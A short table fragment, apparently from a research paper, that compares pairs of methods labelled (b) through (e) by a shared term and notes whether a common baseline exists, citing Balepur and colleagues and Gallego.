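| (b) and (d) | s-, with y- as its target | Yes: Balepur and colleagues |
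| (b) and (e) | s- and the loss | No common baseline |
| (c) and (d) | s- and the loss | No common baseline |
| (c) and (e) | s-, with the labels reversed | Yes: Gallego; Balepur and colleagues |
| (d) and (e) | only the contrast between answers | No common baseline |
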